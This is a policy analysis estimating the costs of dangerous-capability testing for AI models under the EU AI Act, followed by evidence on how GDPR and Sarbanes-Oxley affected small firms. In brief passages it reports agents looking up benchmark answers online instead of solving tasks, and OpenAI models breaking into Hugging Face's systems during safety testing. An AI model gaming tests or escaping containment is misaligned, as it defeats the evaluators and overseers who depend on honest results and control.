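The Future Society estimated the cost of this kind of work in December 2023, before the code of practice existed. It based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models and counted only work beyond the red-teaming that the labs already did.

The Future Society assumes that internal testing takes five people three months. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year, and two are researchers paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Together they cost about €362,500 for the three months. It also assumes that the work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

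Outside evaluation of the smallest model takes one month and costs about €92,000. The cost consists of ten expert-days at $3,000 each, about €34,000 of the developer's own staff time and €30,000 in flat fees. The model has a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation, so the expected cost is about €101,000. For the largest model, the evaluation takes three months and the chance of a repeat is 90%.

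The Future Society estimates that the paperwork costs €360,000 for any model. It added two figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment: €330,000 for a quality management system and €30,000 for technical documentation. The €330,000 already included the documentation of one product, so the estimate seems to count that item twice.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal tests | Outside tests | Paperwork | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
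|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, the compliance cost rises by about 70% while the investment grows 33-fold.

The shares are low partly because the investment figures are high. The Future Society assumed that the developer buys all its chips for a single model. It also included €41.4 million in wages for every model, a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff. At 10^24 FLOP, these wages make up 68% of the investment. A developer that spent €4 million on wages would invest about €23 million, and €824,000 would be 3.5% of that. Renting the chips would raise the share further.

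For a developer that spends only €2 million on its model, the same €824,000 would be 41% of the investment, but this figure isn't a good forecast.

The estimate uses San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society says are usually two to three times the European level. Dividing the developer's own staff costs by 2.5 and leaving out the paperwork reduces the testing cost to about €223,000, or 11% of the investment. But a small developer may have no red team, so it would have to pay for the basic work that the estimate assumes is already done.

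A developer with a €2 million budget would also be well below the EU threshold for testing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, prices an H100, a widely used AI chip, at $2.50 an hour. If the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and a dollar costs €0.90, €2 million buys about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the developer spends nothing on staff or data. That is roughly an eighth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the testing duties begin, so the developer would have to provide documentation but not run safety tests. If computing prices halved three times and the threshold stayed the same, €2 million would buy enough computing to reach it.

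### Computing time and reruns

Public benchmark projects show computing costs most clearly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Their 21,730 runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run and about $4,400 per model.

Most agents cost less than the average to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks at about $800 in fees to the model's owner. A few expensive models presumably account for much of the gap between the median and the average. In Kapoor and colleagues' price list, Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same amount of input text.

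Even a small developer could afford $4,400, but these benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, not cybersecurity, which Kapoor and colleagues left for later. Their $40,000 total includes few repeated runs. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, running everything eight times would raise it to about $320,000.

Repeats matter in tests for dangerous abilities because an attacker can keep trying until the model succeeds. If a model completes a harmful task in a share p of its attempts, the chance that n test runs all miss it is:

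chance of missing = (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of runs, a single run misses the ability 90% of the time and eight runs miss it 43% of the time. The developer needs 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, or 299 runs if the success rate is 1%.

Evaluators also have to repeat tests when they make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found that the examples given to one of their agents contained leaked test data, and they had to discard results that had cost a significant amount to produce. They also found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks.

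### Why better models cost more to test

Models that reason at length before answering cost more to test because they produce much more text, and the tester pays for all of it. When such models were new, the testing company Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 of them and about $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. That averages about $430 per reasoning model, compared with $30 or less per non-reasoning model.

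*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. The cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose.

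Cottier (2025) described the same tension in a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He estimated that thorough and timely evaluation cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, while the price of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold annually. His range is much wider than that of Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra text that reasoning models produce.

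Better models also make old tests useless. If every model scores 95%, the test no longer separates a dangerous model from a harmless one, and somebody has to write a harder test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

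Tests made of long tasks are expensive to calibrate, because people have to do the tasks too. Paying three experts €100 an hour each would cost €300 for a one-hour task and €6,000 for a 20-hour task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more.

Some test materials are expensive to buy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the information for a test with 20 flaws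 would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running models on it. One frontier lab told him its model could find new flaws itself, which might make the test cheaper for that lab than for anyone else.

Containing a model during testing can also become a major cost. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. An ordinary locked-down server is enough unless a model is capable of such a break-in, in which case the developer needs a much stronger barrier and people watching the model.

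### The price of a minimal programme

Public contracts are the best available guide to what testing costs. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes the prices it pays. DSIT paid £999,600 for simulated company networks for cyberattack tests, with tasks, automatic graders and human results included (DSIT, 2025). It paid £545,000 for a set of "capture the flag" tests, which check single hacking skills (DSIT, 2025). DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) estimated that chemistry and biology evaluations would cost £950,000 over 12 months.

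Some evaluations need human participants. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helps. DSIT (2025) agreed to pay RAND Europe £692,955 for a series of these studies on cyber threats. In another contract, DSIT (2025) set aside £5 million to recruit and pay participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of how models affect people. That averages £83,000 to £125,000 per study, excluding the researchers' time.

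A developer would not have to match these budgets, because the institute builds tests for many companies' models. The estimate below is for a company that adapts public tests where it can and whose model has just passed 10^25 FLOP. It assumes €1,000 a day for the company's own specialists and engineers, and exchange rates of €1.15 to the pound and €0.90 to the dollar.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
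|---|---|---|
| Internal testing staff | 3 people for 20 days on each of the 4 risks | €240,000 |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | 2 people for 20 days | €40,000 |
| Test design | €50,000 per risk to adapt public tests | €200,000 |
| Human study of manipulation | Average price per study in the UK contract | €120,000 |
| Computing time and reruns | 8 passes at €5,000 for each of the other 3 risks | €120,000 |
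| Outside evaluators | 2 experts for 20 days on each risk at $3,000 a day | €432,000 |
| Secure access | 100 days to build a test environment and support the evaluators | €100,000 |
| Total | | €1.25 million |

The €5,000 for a pass falls between two prices in the EvalEval article: up to $2,829 for one full run of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and about $9,500 for one run of PaperBench, in which agents replicate published AI research. These are mostly prices for outside customers, and a developer that runs its own model pays only for the chips.

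People's time makes up about two-thirds of the total, and computing only a tenth. Testing the next model would cost about €1.04 million if the company could reuse three-quarters of the test design and most of the secure environment. A company that releases three models a year would spend more than €3 million on testing in its first year, which is consistent with Cottier's "millions of dollars".

The total is about twice what The Future Society allowed for testing at 10^25 FLOP, mainly because of the outside evaluators. The Future Society's estimate implies an average of 15 expert-days, including repeat evaluations, while this total assumes 160, with two experts spending 20 days on each of four risks. The code doesn't specify how many experts each risk needs. With one per risk, the total falls to about €1.04 million.

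Other assumptions could raise the total more. Running every test 29 times instead of eight brings it to €1.57 million. The total is about €2.9 million if the company can't use public tests for cyberattacks and for chemistry and biology, and has to commission its own at the prices DSIT paid or expected for the capture-the-flag and chemistry and biology work. The company could also identify systemic risks beyond the four, each with its own tests.

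Testing one model a year at €1.25 million would cost 25% of revenue for a developer with €5 million in revenue, 2.5% for one with €50 million and about 0.13% for one with €1 billion. The smallest developer's share is the hardest for defenders of the rules to justify, but that developer would need investors' money to train the model, since renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about €15.6 million at the price used above. Testing would add 8% to that chip cost, and it equals about 0.5% of The Future Society's €234 million investment figure. The real share for a company at the threshold is probably between 0.5% and 8%, because training also requires spending on staff, data and failed experiments.

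### The supply of outside evaluators

The outside evaluators' fee is the largest item in the programme, and paying it may not be enough to get a thorough evaluation. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code's example of 20 business days is at least four times as long.

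These shortages have more to do with release schedules than with evaluators' fees. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill because access is voluntary. A small developer under less pressure to release quickly could offer a month of access, which might attract evaluators who are tired of five-day tests.

Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people who know how to set up the technical and legal safeguards, and suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators. They think the lowest of their three levels of access, which only lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. The highest level lets evaluators inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, so the developer has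 to guard against leaks and theft. A developer with a weaker model may therefore save on security as well as on testing.

The number of firms qualified to run evaluations probably varies with the type of risk. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 from small and medium-sized firms, for a contract worth up to £5 million on cyber and autonomous abilities. That suggests a reasonable number of firms work in this field, though a bid doesn't prove that a firm can do the work.

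Regulators and developers hire from the same pool of testing specialists. The EU's AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for help testing general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, lists €6.8 million of this for the code's four specified risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names six organisations that will share the CBRN work over three years. EquiStamp is one of them, and FAR.AI will also work on manipulation under another part of the tender. Some of these specialists may have to turn down a developer's request because they are busy or would be testing the same model for the regulator. Illinois will add to the demand in 2028, when its annual audits begin.

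The code lets a developer launch a model without outside tests if it searches early for qualified testers and finds none, such as after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In the example, skipping outside tests would save €432,000, but the developer might need stronger safeguards to compensate for the missing evidence.

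### Whether a developer behind the frontier can test more cheaply

A developer that trails the leaders can use tests that others have already designed, and its computing costs fall quickly. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a set of runs that costs €100,000 on a frontier model today would cost €10,000 to €20,000 a year from now on a new model with the same score. The saving may be smaller for weaker models. On one science benchmark, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

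Shared software cuts the set-up work too. Preparing a benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built their software, and now it takes hours. The EvalEval article proposes that testers publish their detailed results in a common format, so that the next team doesn't pay for the same runs again. This would help most with models that several groups test, because a small developer's new model has no earlier results to reuse.

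Testers can also shorten some benchmarks. According to the same article, researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best, and there is no general shortcut for tests in which the agent trains a model. Evaluating the most worrying abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, requires agent tests. A short test that ranks models correctly can also miss a rare dangerous ability, because ranking depends on typical performance.

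None of these savings reduces the total cost much. If computing became 90% cheaper, the programme in the example would cost €1.14 million instead of €1.25 million. To save more, a small developer has to do less of the work that takes people's time.

Under the code's recitals, a developer doesn't need state-of-the-art methods if a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A developer could start by screening the model on public tests. Three people working for 20 days on all four risks would cost €60,000, and adapting and running the tests might cost another €30,000. If the model fails even the easy tasks in every area, the developer might be able to stop at €90,000. If it does well in one area, such as hacking, a full evaluation of that risk adds about €313,000, a quarter of the cost of the full programme, for a total of roughly €400,000.

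It is uncertain whether the AI Office would accept such a screening. A cheap test can reveal a dangerous ability but rarely proves that the model lacks one, because the model may have failed for lack of the right tools or instructions. The developer still needs someone skilled enough to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was inadequate, and that person costs as much for a weak model as for a strong one.

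Frequent testing during development can also be expensive for small models. The EvalEval article cites Pythia, a family of 16 research models, each released with 154 intermediate versions. Researchers found that evaluating all these versions could cost more than training the models. The code lets developers choose appropriate points for their lighter tests, so a small developer doesn't have to test that often. However, each test takes a larger share of a small training budget.

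Screening works best for a developer whose model is far less capable than those that worry regulators. How far the model trails the leaders is a poor measure of this, because an ability that helps an attacker remains dangerous after better models appear. Cottier expects new abilities to become much cheaper to run soon after they appear at the frontier. A developer a year behind could therefore train a model with the same hacking skills that made last year's leading model expensive to test. It would pay less for computing and could reuse the leader's published tests, but it would still need its own experts to check whether its safeguards work.

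## Whether earlier regulations drove out small firms

AI laws are too new for economists to have measured their effect on any market, so the best evidence comes from older rules that also made firms keep records, assign responsible staff and pay for checks. The two most useful are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers financial reporting by listed companies.

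The two earlier cases are more relevant to firms that build products on other companies' models. Such a firm can start with a few engineers and little money, much like an app developer in 2018. Neither case is a good guide to frontier labs, because training a frontier model costs far more than testing it, so few small firms would enter that market even without regulation.

### Profits and data costs under the GDPR

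The GDPR became law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any firm that targets people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) uses the 2011 to 2020 accounts of 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries outside the EU. It compares industries that sell a large share of their output to EU consumers with industries that sell little there, before and after 2018. Profits fell by 2.1% at the more exposed technology firms, while sales did not change significantly. One-off expenses and wage bills rose but ordinary operating costs did not, which suggests that firms were mostly paying to prepare for the regulation. The loss first appeared in 2017 and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. The effect on profits across all industries in the sample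 was not significant.

Whether small companies lost more than large ones depends on the measure of size. Frey and Presidente found no difference when they sorted companies by sales. When they sorted by number of employees, the loss was about two percentage points larger for small companies, and when they sorted by assets, only small companies had a significant loss. They urge caution because their database over-represents large, old and productive companies. They also count a company as small if it is below the national average. A few very large companies raise that average, so the "small" group probably includes many companies much bigger than a start-up.

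Larger figures from an earlier version of this research still circulate, but the 2024 results supersede them. In *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente put the average fall in profits at 8%, and Tech Monitor reported a fall of about 12% for small IT firms and 4.6% for large ones.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used more direct data from a global cloud-computing provider, with seven years of monthly records covering tens of thousands of firms. (One of the four researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud computing.) They compared firms operating only within the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American firms.

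Demirer and colleagues estimated from these cuts that the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive to hold, with an increase of 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. The earlier burden ratio formula assumed that variable compliance costs take the same share of revenue at every firm size. Here, small firms also paid more per unit of data, in addition to any fixed costs, which the estimates exclude.

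The cost increases were small, though. At software firms, the GDPR raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. These inputs amount to about 12% of revenue, so total production costs rose by about 0.6%, compared with 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Even if the percentage increase were twice as large for the smallest software firms as for the largest, the difference would be a fraction of 1% of their costs, which would rarely force a firm to close.

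Fixed costs could matter more. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firms paid about 41 times as much, but this was a smaller share of their revenue if that revenue was more than 41 times as high, as it often would be.

Neither group of researchers could observe small firms closing or never starting, which is what a16z fears most. Companies enter and leave Frey and Presidente's database when its coverage changes, even if they haven't opened or closed. Demirer and colleagues based their cost estimates on firms that used the cloud both before and after the GDPR, which leaves out every firm that failed in between.

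We can probably infer little about AI laws from the 26% fall in storage, because these laws mostly add testing and paperwork and don't make data itself more expensive to keep. If the difference between small and large firms arose because large firms have better resources for compliance, as Demirer and colleagues suggest, it is more likely than the fall in storage to recur under AI laws.

### How websites' choices favoured the largest vendors

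Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Much of this involves personal data, so every vendor added to a website's legal risk after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded each site's vendors. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% and vendor concentration had risen by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for most of the rise in concentration.

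Concentration can rise like this without any vendor closing. A common index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose one large vendor serves 600 websites and four small vendors serve 100 each. The index is:

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

If websites drop a quarter of their contracts with the small vendors and keep all their contracts with the large one, the large vendor's share rises to two-thirds and each small vendor's share falls to one-twelfth. The index rises 18%, to 0.47, although the large vendor has gained no customers.

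By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising. Concentration among advertising vendors rose by 25% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level at the end of the year.

The rebound is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so even after returning to the old level, they could still have been using fewer vendors than they would have without the GDPR. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have decided it was safe to bring their vendors back. The effect lasted longer in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A strictly enforced AI law might therefore have more lasting effects on competition than the GDPR had in its first year.

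Whatever its own compliance costs, a small vendor could have obeyed every rule and still lost customers who thought Google was the safer choice. A bank buying hiring software in 2028 may reason the same way. Website owners moved away from lesser-known vendors in the weeks after the GDPR took effect, though defenders of the AI Act hope that mandatory testing will reassure buyers about such sellers.

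### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The most dramatic figures come from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 apps disappeared, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter.

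Users lost much less than these numbers suggest, because the departing apps accounted for only 3.3% of usage. The GDPR also probably did not cause most of the departures. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet minimum technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Google probably removed these apps itself, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have chosen the same day. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed roughly constant that spring.

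Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that 30% of apps that requested sensitive data left within a quarter, against 16% of other apps. That fits the GDPR explanation, but Google had also been threatening to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. A control group would help separate the two causes, but Janßen and colleagues couldn't find one because the GDPR affected developers almost everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU.

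The evidence on new apps is stronger. After the GDPR took effect, the number of new apps per quarter in Google's store fell by 47%. It also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The decline lasted: about 60,000 new apps a quarter appeared in Google's store in 2020, compared with around 200,000 before the GDPR. Some of the decline may reflect an ageing market, since by 2018 both stores already had many apps for most purposes.

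Developers' accounts suggest that the GDPR was at least part of the reason. In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app that was already finished. However, a developer can withdraw an app and stay in business, and the survey could not reach developers who had given up.

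Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, since otherwise the GDPR would mainly have discouraged apps that nobody wanted. A cost that deters weak entrants therefore also deters some that would have done well.

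This is the closest parallel to firms that build AI products, because in both markets entry is cheap and success is hard to predict. But the effect may differ in size for AI firms. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small cost is enough to stop them. A company selling hiring software expects more revenue but also faces much higher compliance costs, roughly €162,000 for a first product in the earlier example of a ten-person firm.

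| Effect after the GDPR | Size | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profits at exposed technology firms | 2.1% | No longer significant from 2019 |
| Higher concentration among all website vendors | 17% | Gone by the end of 2018 |
| Higher concentration among advertising vendors | 25% | 6.3% at the end of 2018 |
| Less data stored by EU firms than by US firms | 26% | Measured after two years |
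| Fewer new apps in Google's store | 47% | Still low in 2020 |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the $75 million threshold

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to check those controls. Companies with a public float below $75 million were allowed to delay, and Congress exempted them from the auditor's check permanently in 2010. (The public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold.)

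Peter Iliev used this threshold as a natural experiment in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies just above and just below $75 million are otherwise much alike, so any difference between them is probably due to the rule. He found that section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively, one of its purposes, but also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

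Some companies avoided the rule by staying small. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that companies with a reason to stay below the threshold invested less than comparable companies, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. For example, a company with a float of $70 million might consider a project that would earn $400,000 a year and raise its float to $80 million, above the threshold. If the auditor's check cost $500,000 a year, the company would be better off without the project.

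In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu counted the companies just below several regulatory thresholds and estimated how high the cost of regulation must be to keep so many of them there. For the median listed company, disclosure and governance rules together cost 4.1% of its market value. The rules did more to discourage private companies from listing than to drive listed companies off the exchange. The GDPR similarly had its clearest effect on new apps. But regulation explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of American listed companies.

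A company can avoid section 404 by staying private and still sell the same products to the same customers. A start-up with a high-risk AI product can avoid the EU's requirements only by leaving the EU market or changing what the product does. But section 404 is a closer match for AI law than the GDPR in one way, because its assessment recurs every year, as does the upkeep of an AI quality management system. There is therefore less reason to expect the burden of AI law to fade after a year or two.

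### Why mid-sized American firms pay the largest share

Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms from privacy rules based on size. American regulation in general already contains many size-based exemptions, and they seem to have changed which firms bear the largest burden.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, studied about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and used the ratings to estimate the share of a firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average share was 1.34% on their narrowest definition and 3.33% on their broadest, which includes tax.

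The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. By this measure, the smallest firms had the lightest burden, and the largest firms' share was about 25% higher than theirs.

A simple example shows how exemptions can produce this pattern. Suppose compliance costs every firm 1% of its wage bill, and additional rules cost each firm €200,000 a year regardless of its size. In the last column, firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from the additional rules.

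| Employees | Wage bill | Compliance share, no exemption | Compliance share, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €1 million | 21% | 1% |
| 500 | €25 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | €500 million | 1.04% | 1.04% |

Without the exemption, the share falls steadily as firms grow, which is consistent with a16z's argument. But with the exemption, the firm with 500 employees has the highest share, because it is too large to qualify and too small to spread the fixed cost widely. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation: regulators imposed fewer requirements on small firms, and large firms saved money by giving the work to specialists. They found no evidence that differences in enforcement had a sizeable effect.

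Regulation therefore doesn't always burden the smallest firms most in the United States as a whole, but a particular rule with no exemption for small firms still may. The AI Act's high-risk duties have no such exemption, so a five-person company with a high-risk product is closer to the 21% in the example than to the 1%.

Trebbi and colleagues also miss some costs that new firms face. They studied only existing firms and did not separately count the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. They left out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In the surveys they cite, these payments make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share is probably higher for a start-up without a lawyer on its staff.

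Their method also relies on job titles, so an engineer at a ten-person company who spends one day a week on compliance counts the same as one who spends none. As a partial check, they analysed 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did, even for the same occupation. This check would still miss compliance work that a founder does personally.

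### Contract clauses that spread and codes of conduct that didn't

The GDPR also introduced or continued several kinds of shared document, and firms have treated them very differently. One kind is standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract for sending personal data outside the EU. The European Commission publishes the text, and the sender and recipient fill in the details and sign. In a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY, 88% of respondents said they relied on these clauses for such transfers.

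Codes of conduct were also supposed to help, by explaining what the GDPR requires in a particular industry. Regulators approved the first two codes covering several EU countries only in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect, and both were for cloud-computing providers. Few firms have joined any code. Amazon, which sells cloud services and has an interest in lighter rules, still asks the EU to make codes and certification "simple and affordable".

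Standard contractual clauses meet an immediate need. A firm that wants to use an American payroll service needs the clauses or something equivalent if no other legal basis covers the transfer of personal data. It does not need a regulator's permission if it uses them unchanged. A code of conduct offers a vaguer benefit. Membership can count as evidence that a firm complies, but a regulator can still investigate and fine the firm.

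Codes also take more work and money to create and use. An industry association has to draft the code, persuade regulators to approve it and arrange for an accredited body to monitor the members. A firm that joins must accept that monitoring and usually pays for it. The clauses are free, and lawyers on both sides already know them. This especially helps a start-up, because it can offer a large customer the same text that Microsoft offers and has less to negotiate.

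Even the clauses have become more expensive to use. In July 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that a firm must also consider whether the destination country's law undermines the protections in the clauses. Two firms can sign the same contract in minutes, but a ten-person company may need a lawyer to assess American surveillance law. The ruling left the template's text unchanged but raised the adaptation cost in the earlier formula for every user.

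The AI Act's model contract terms look most like the GDPR's clauses, because both are standard texts for two companies to sign. But the AI Act's terms are voluntary, and a reluctant supplier has no comparable reason to use them. The Act's simplified technical documentation form has more legal force, but only for firms that need an outside assessor, such as a small maker of medical devices.

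## Whether size thresholds and exemptions protect small developers

Exemptions have spared the smallest American firms much of the cost of regulation. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also exclude almost every small developer, as do the AI Act's testing duties for models. But the Act's high-risk duties apply to firms of any size, though small firms get lighter paperwork and lower fines.

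### Five ways to draw the line

Legislators can't directly measure how dangerous a model is or whether its developer can afford to comply, so they use something easier to measure. Any such substitute wrongly exempts some developers and wrongly covers others.

| Test | Where legislators have used it | Whom it catches by mistake | Whom it misses | How a firm can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU and all three states | A start-up that spends its investors' money on one large, harmless model | A capable model that took little computing to train | Stop training just below the limit |
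| Training cost | An early New York bill | The same start-up | A capable model that was cheap to train | Count only the final training run |
| Revenue | All three states | A rich company whose model is harmless | A well-funded lab with no sales yet | Delay sales |
| Headcount | EU reliefs for smaller firms | A firm with many staff and little money | A small team with millions of users | Use contractors |
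| Type of use | EU high-risk list | A tiny firm with few customers | A general chatbot that managers use to compare job applicants | Describe the product more narrowly |

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would need to train on about 24 trillion tokens (fragments of text) to reach 10^25 FLOP. The main advantage of this test is that a developer can do this calculation before training, so it knows its duties in advance. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. Through distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, a developer can give the small model some of the stronger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

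Cost is harder to determine. The early version of New York's RAISE Act applied to labs that spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Appenzeller and Perault object that several companies often contribute to one model. Their example is a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made by training Meta's open Llama model on reasoning examples. They estimate that the final run cost less than $1,000, the research behind the examples cost millions, and all of the two companies' related research cost close to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would cover the model only if all of that related research counted.

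Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts. The state laws also count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the rules by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. But the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, defines affiliates by control, so an investor with a 30% stake and no control would not count as an affiliate.

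The EU's size test treats the same stake more strictly. The Commission recommendation that defines an SME normally requires a firm to add a proportionate share of the staff and turnover of any company that owns at least 25% of it. If a company with 10,000 employees owns 30% of a ten-person start-up, the start-up counts as having 3,010 employees and is not an SME. Venture capital funds are a partial exception, so many start-ups keep their SME status after raising money.

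### The EU's model thresholds

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model carries no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of business users. This allows the Commission to address a dangerous model trained with little compute, but it also means that staying below 10^25 FLOP does not guarantee a small developer an exemption.

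A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence is exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk or the developer charges for it.

Most firms that modify another company's model use well under one-third of the original training compute, the threshold for becoming a model provider. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed the threshold, a firm would have to fine-tune that model on more than 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about €3.3 million at the chip price used earlier. A start-up that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens uses one five-hundredth of that compute and pays about €6,600.

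A start-up that builds a high-risk product on an open model may find it harder to get information about the model. The developer of a free, open model below 10^25 FLOP does not have to prepare documentation for firms that build on it, but must still make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses it. The European Union exempts suppliers of open-source components from this second duty unless the component is a general-purpose model. Since July 2026, EU law has also listed a breach of the duty as grounds for a fine. This gives the start-up some leverage, but a developer that gives its model away is unlikely to negotiate with thousands of firms that downloaded it.

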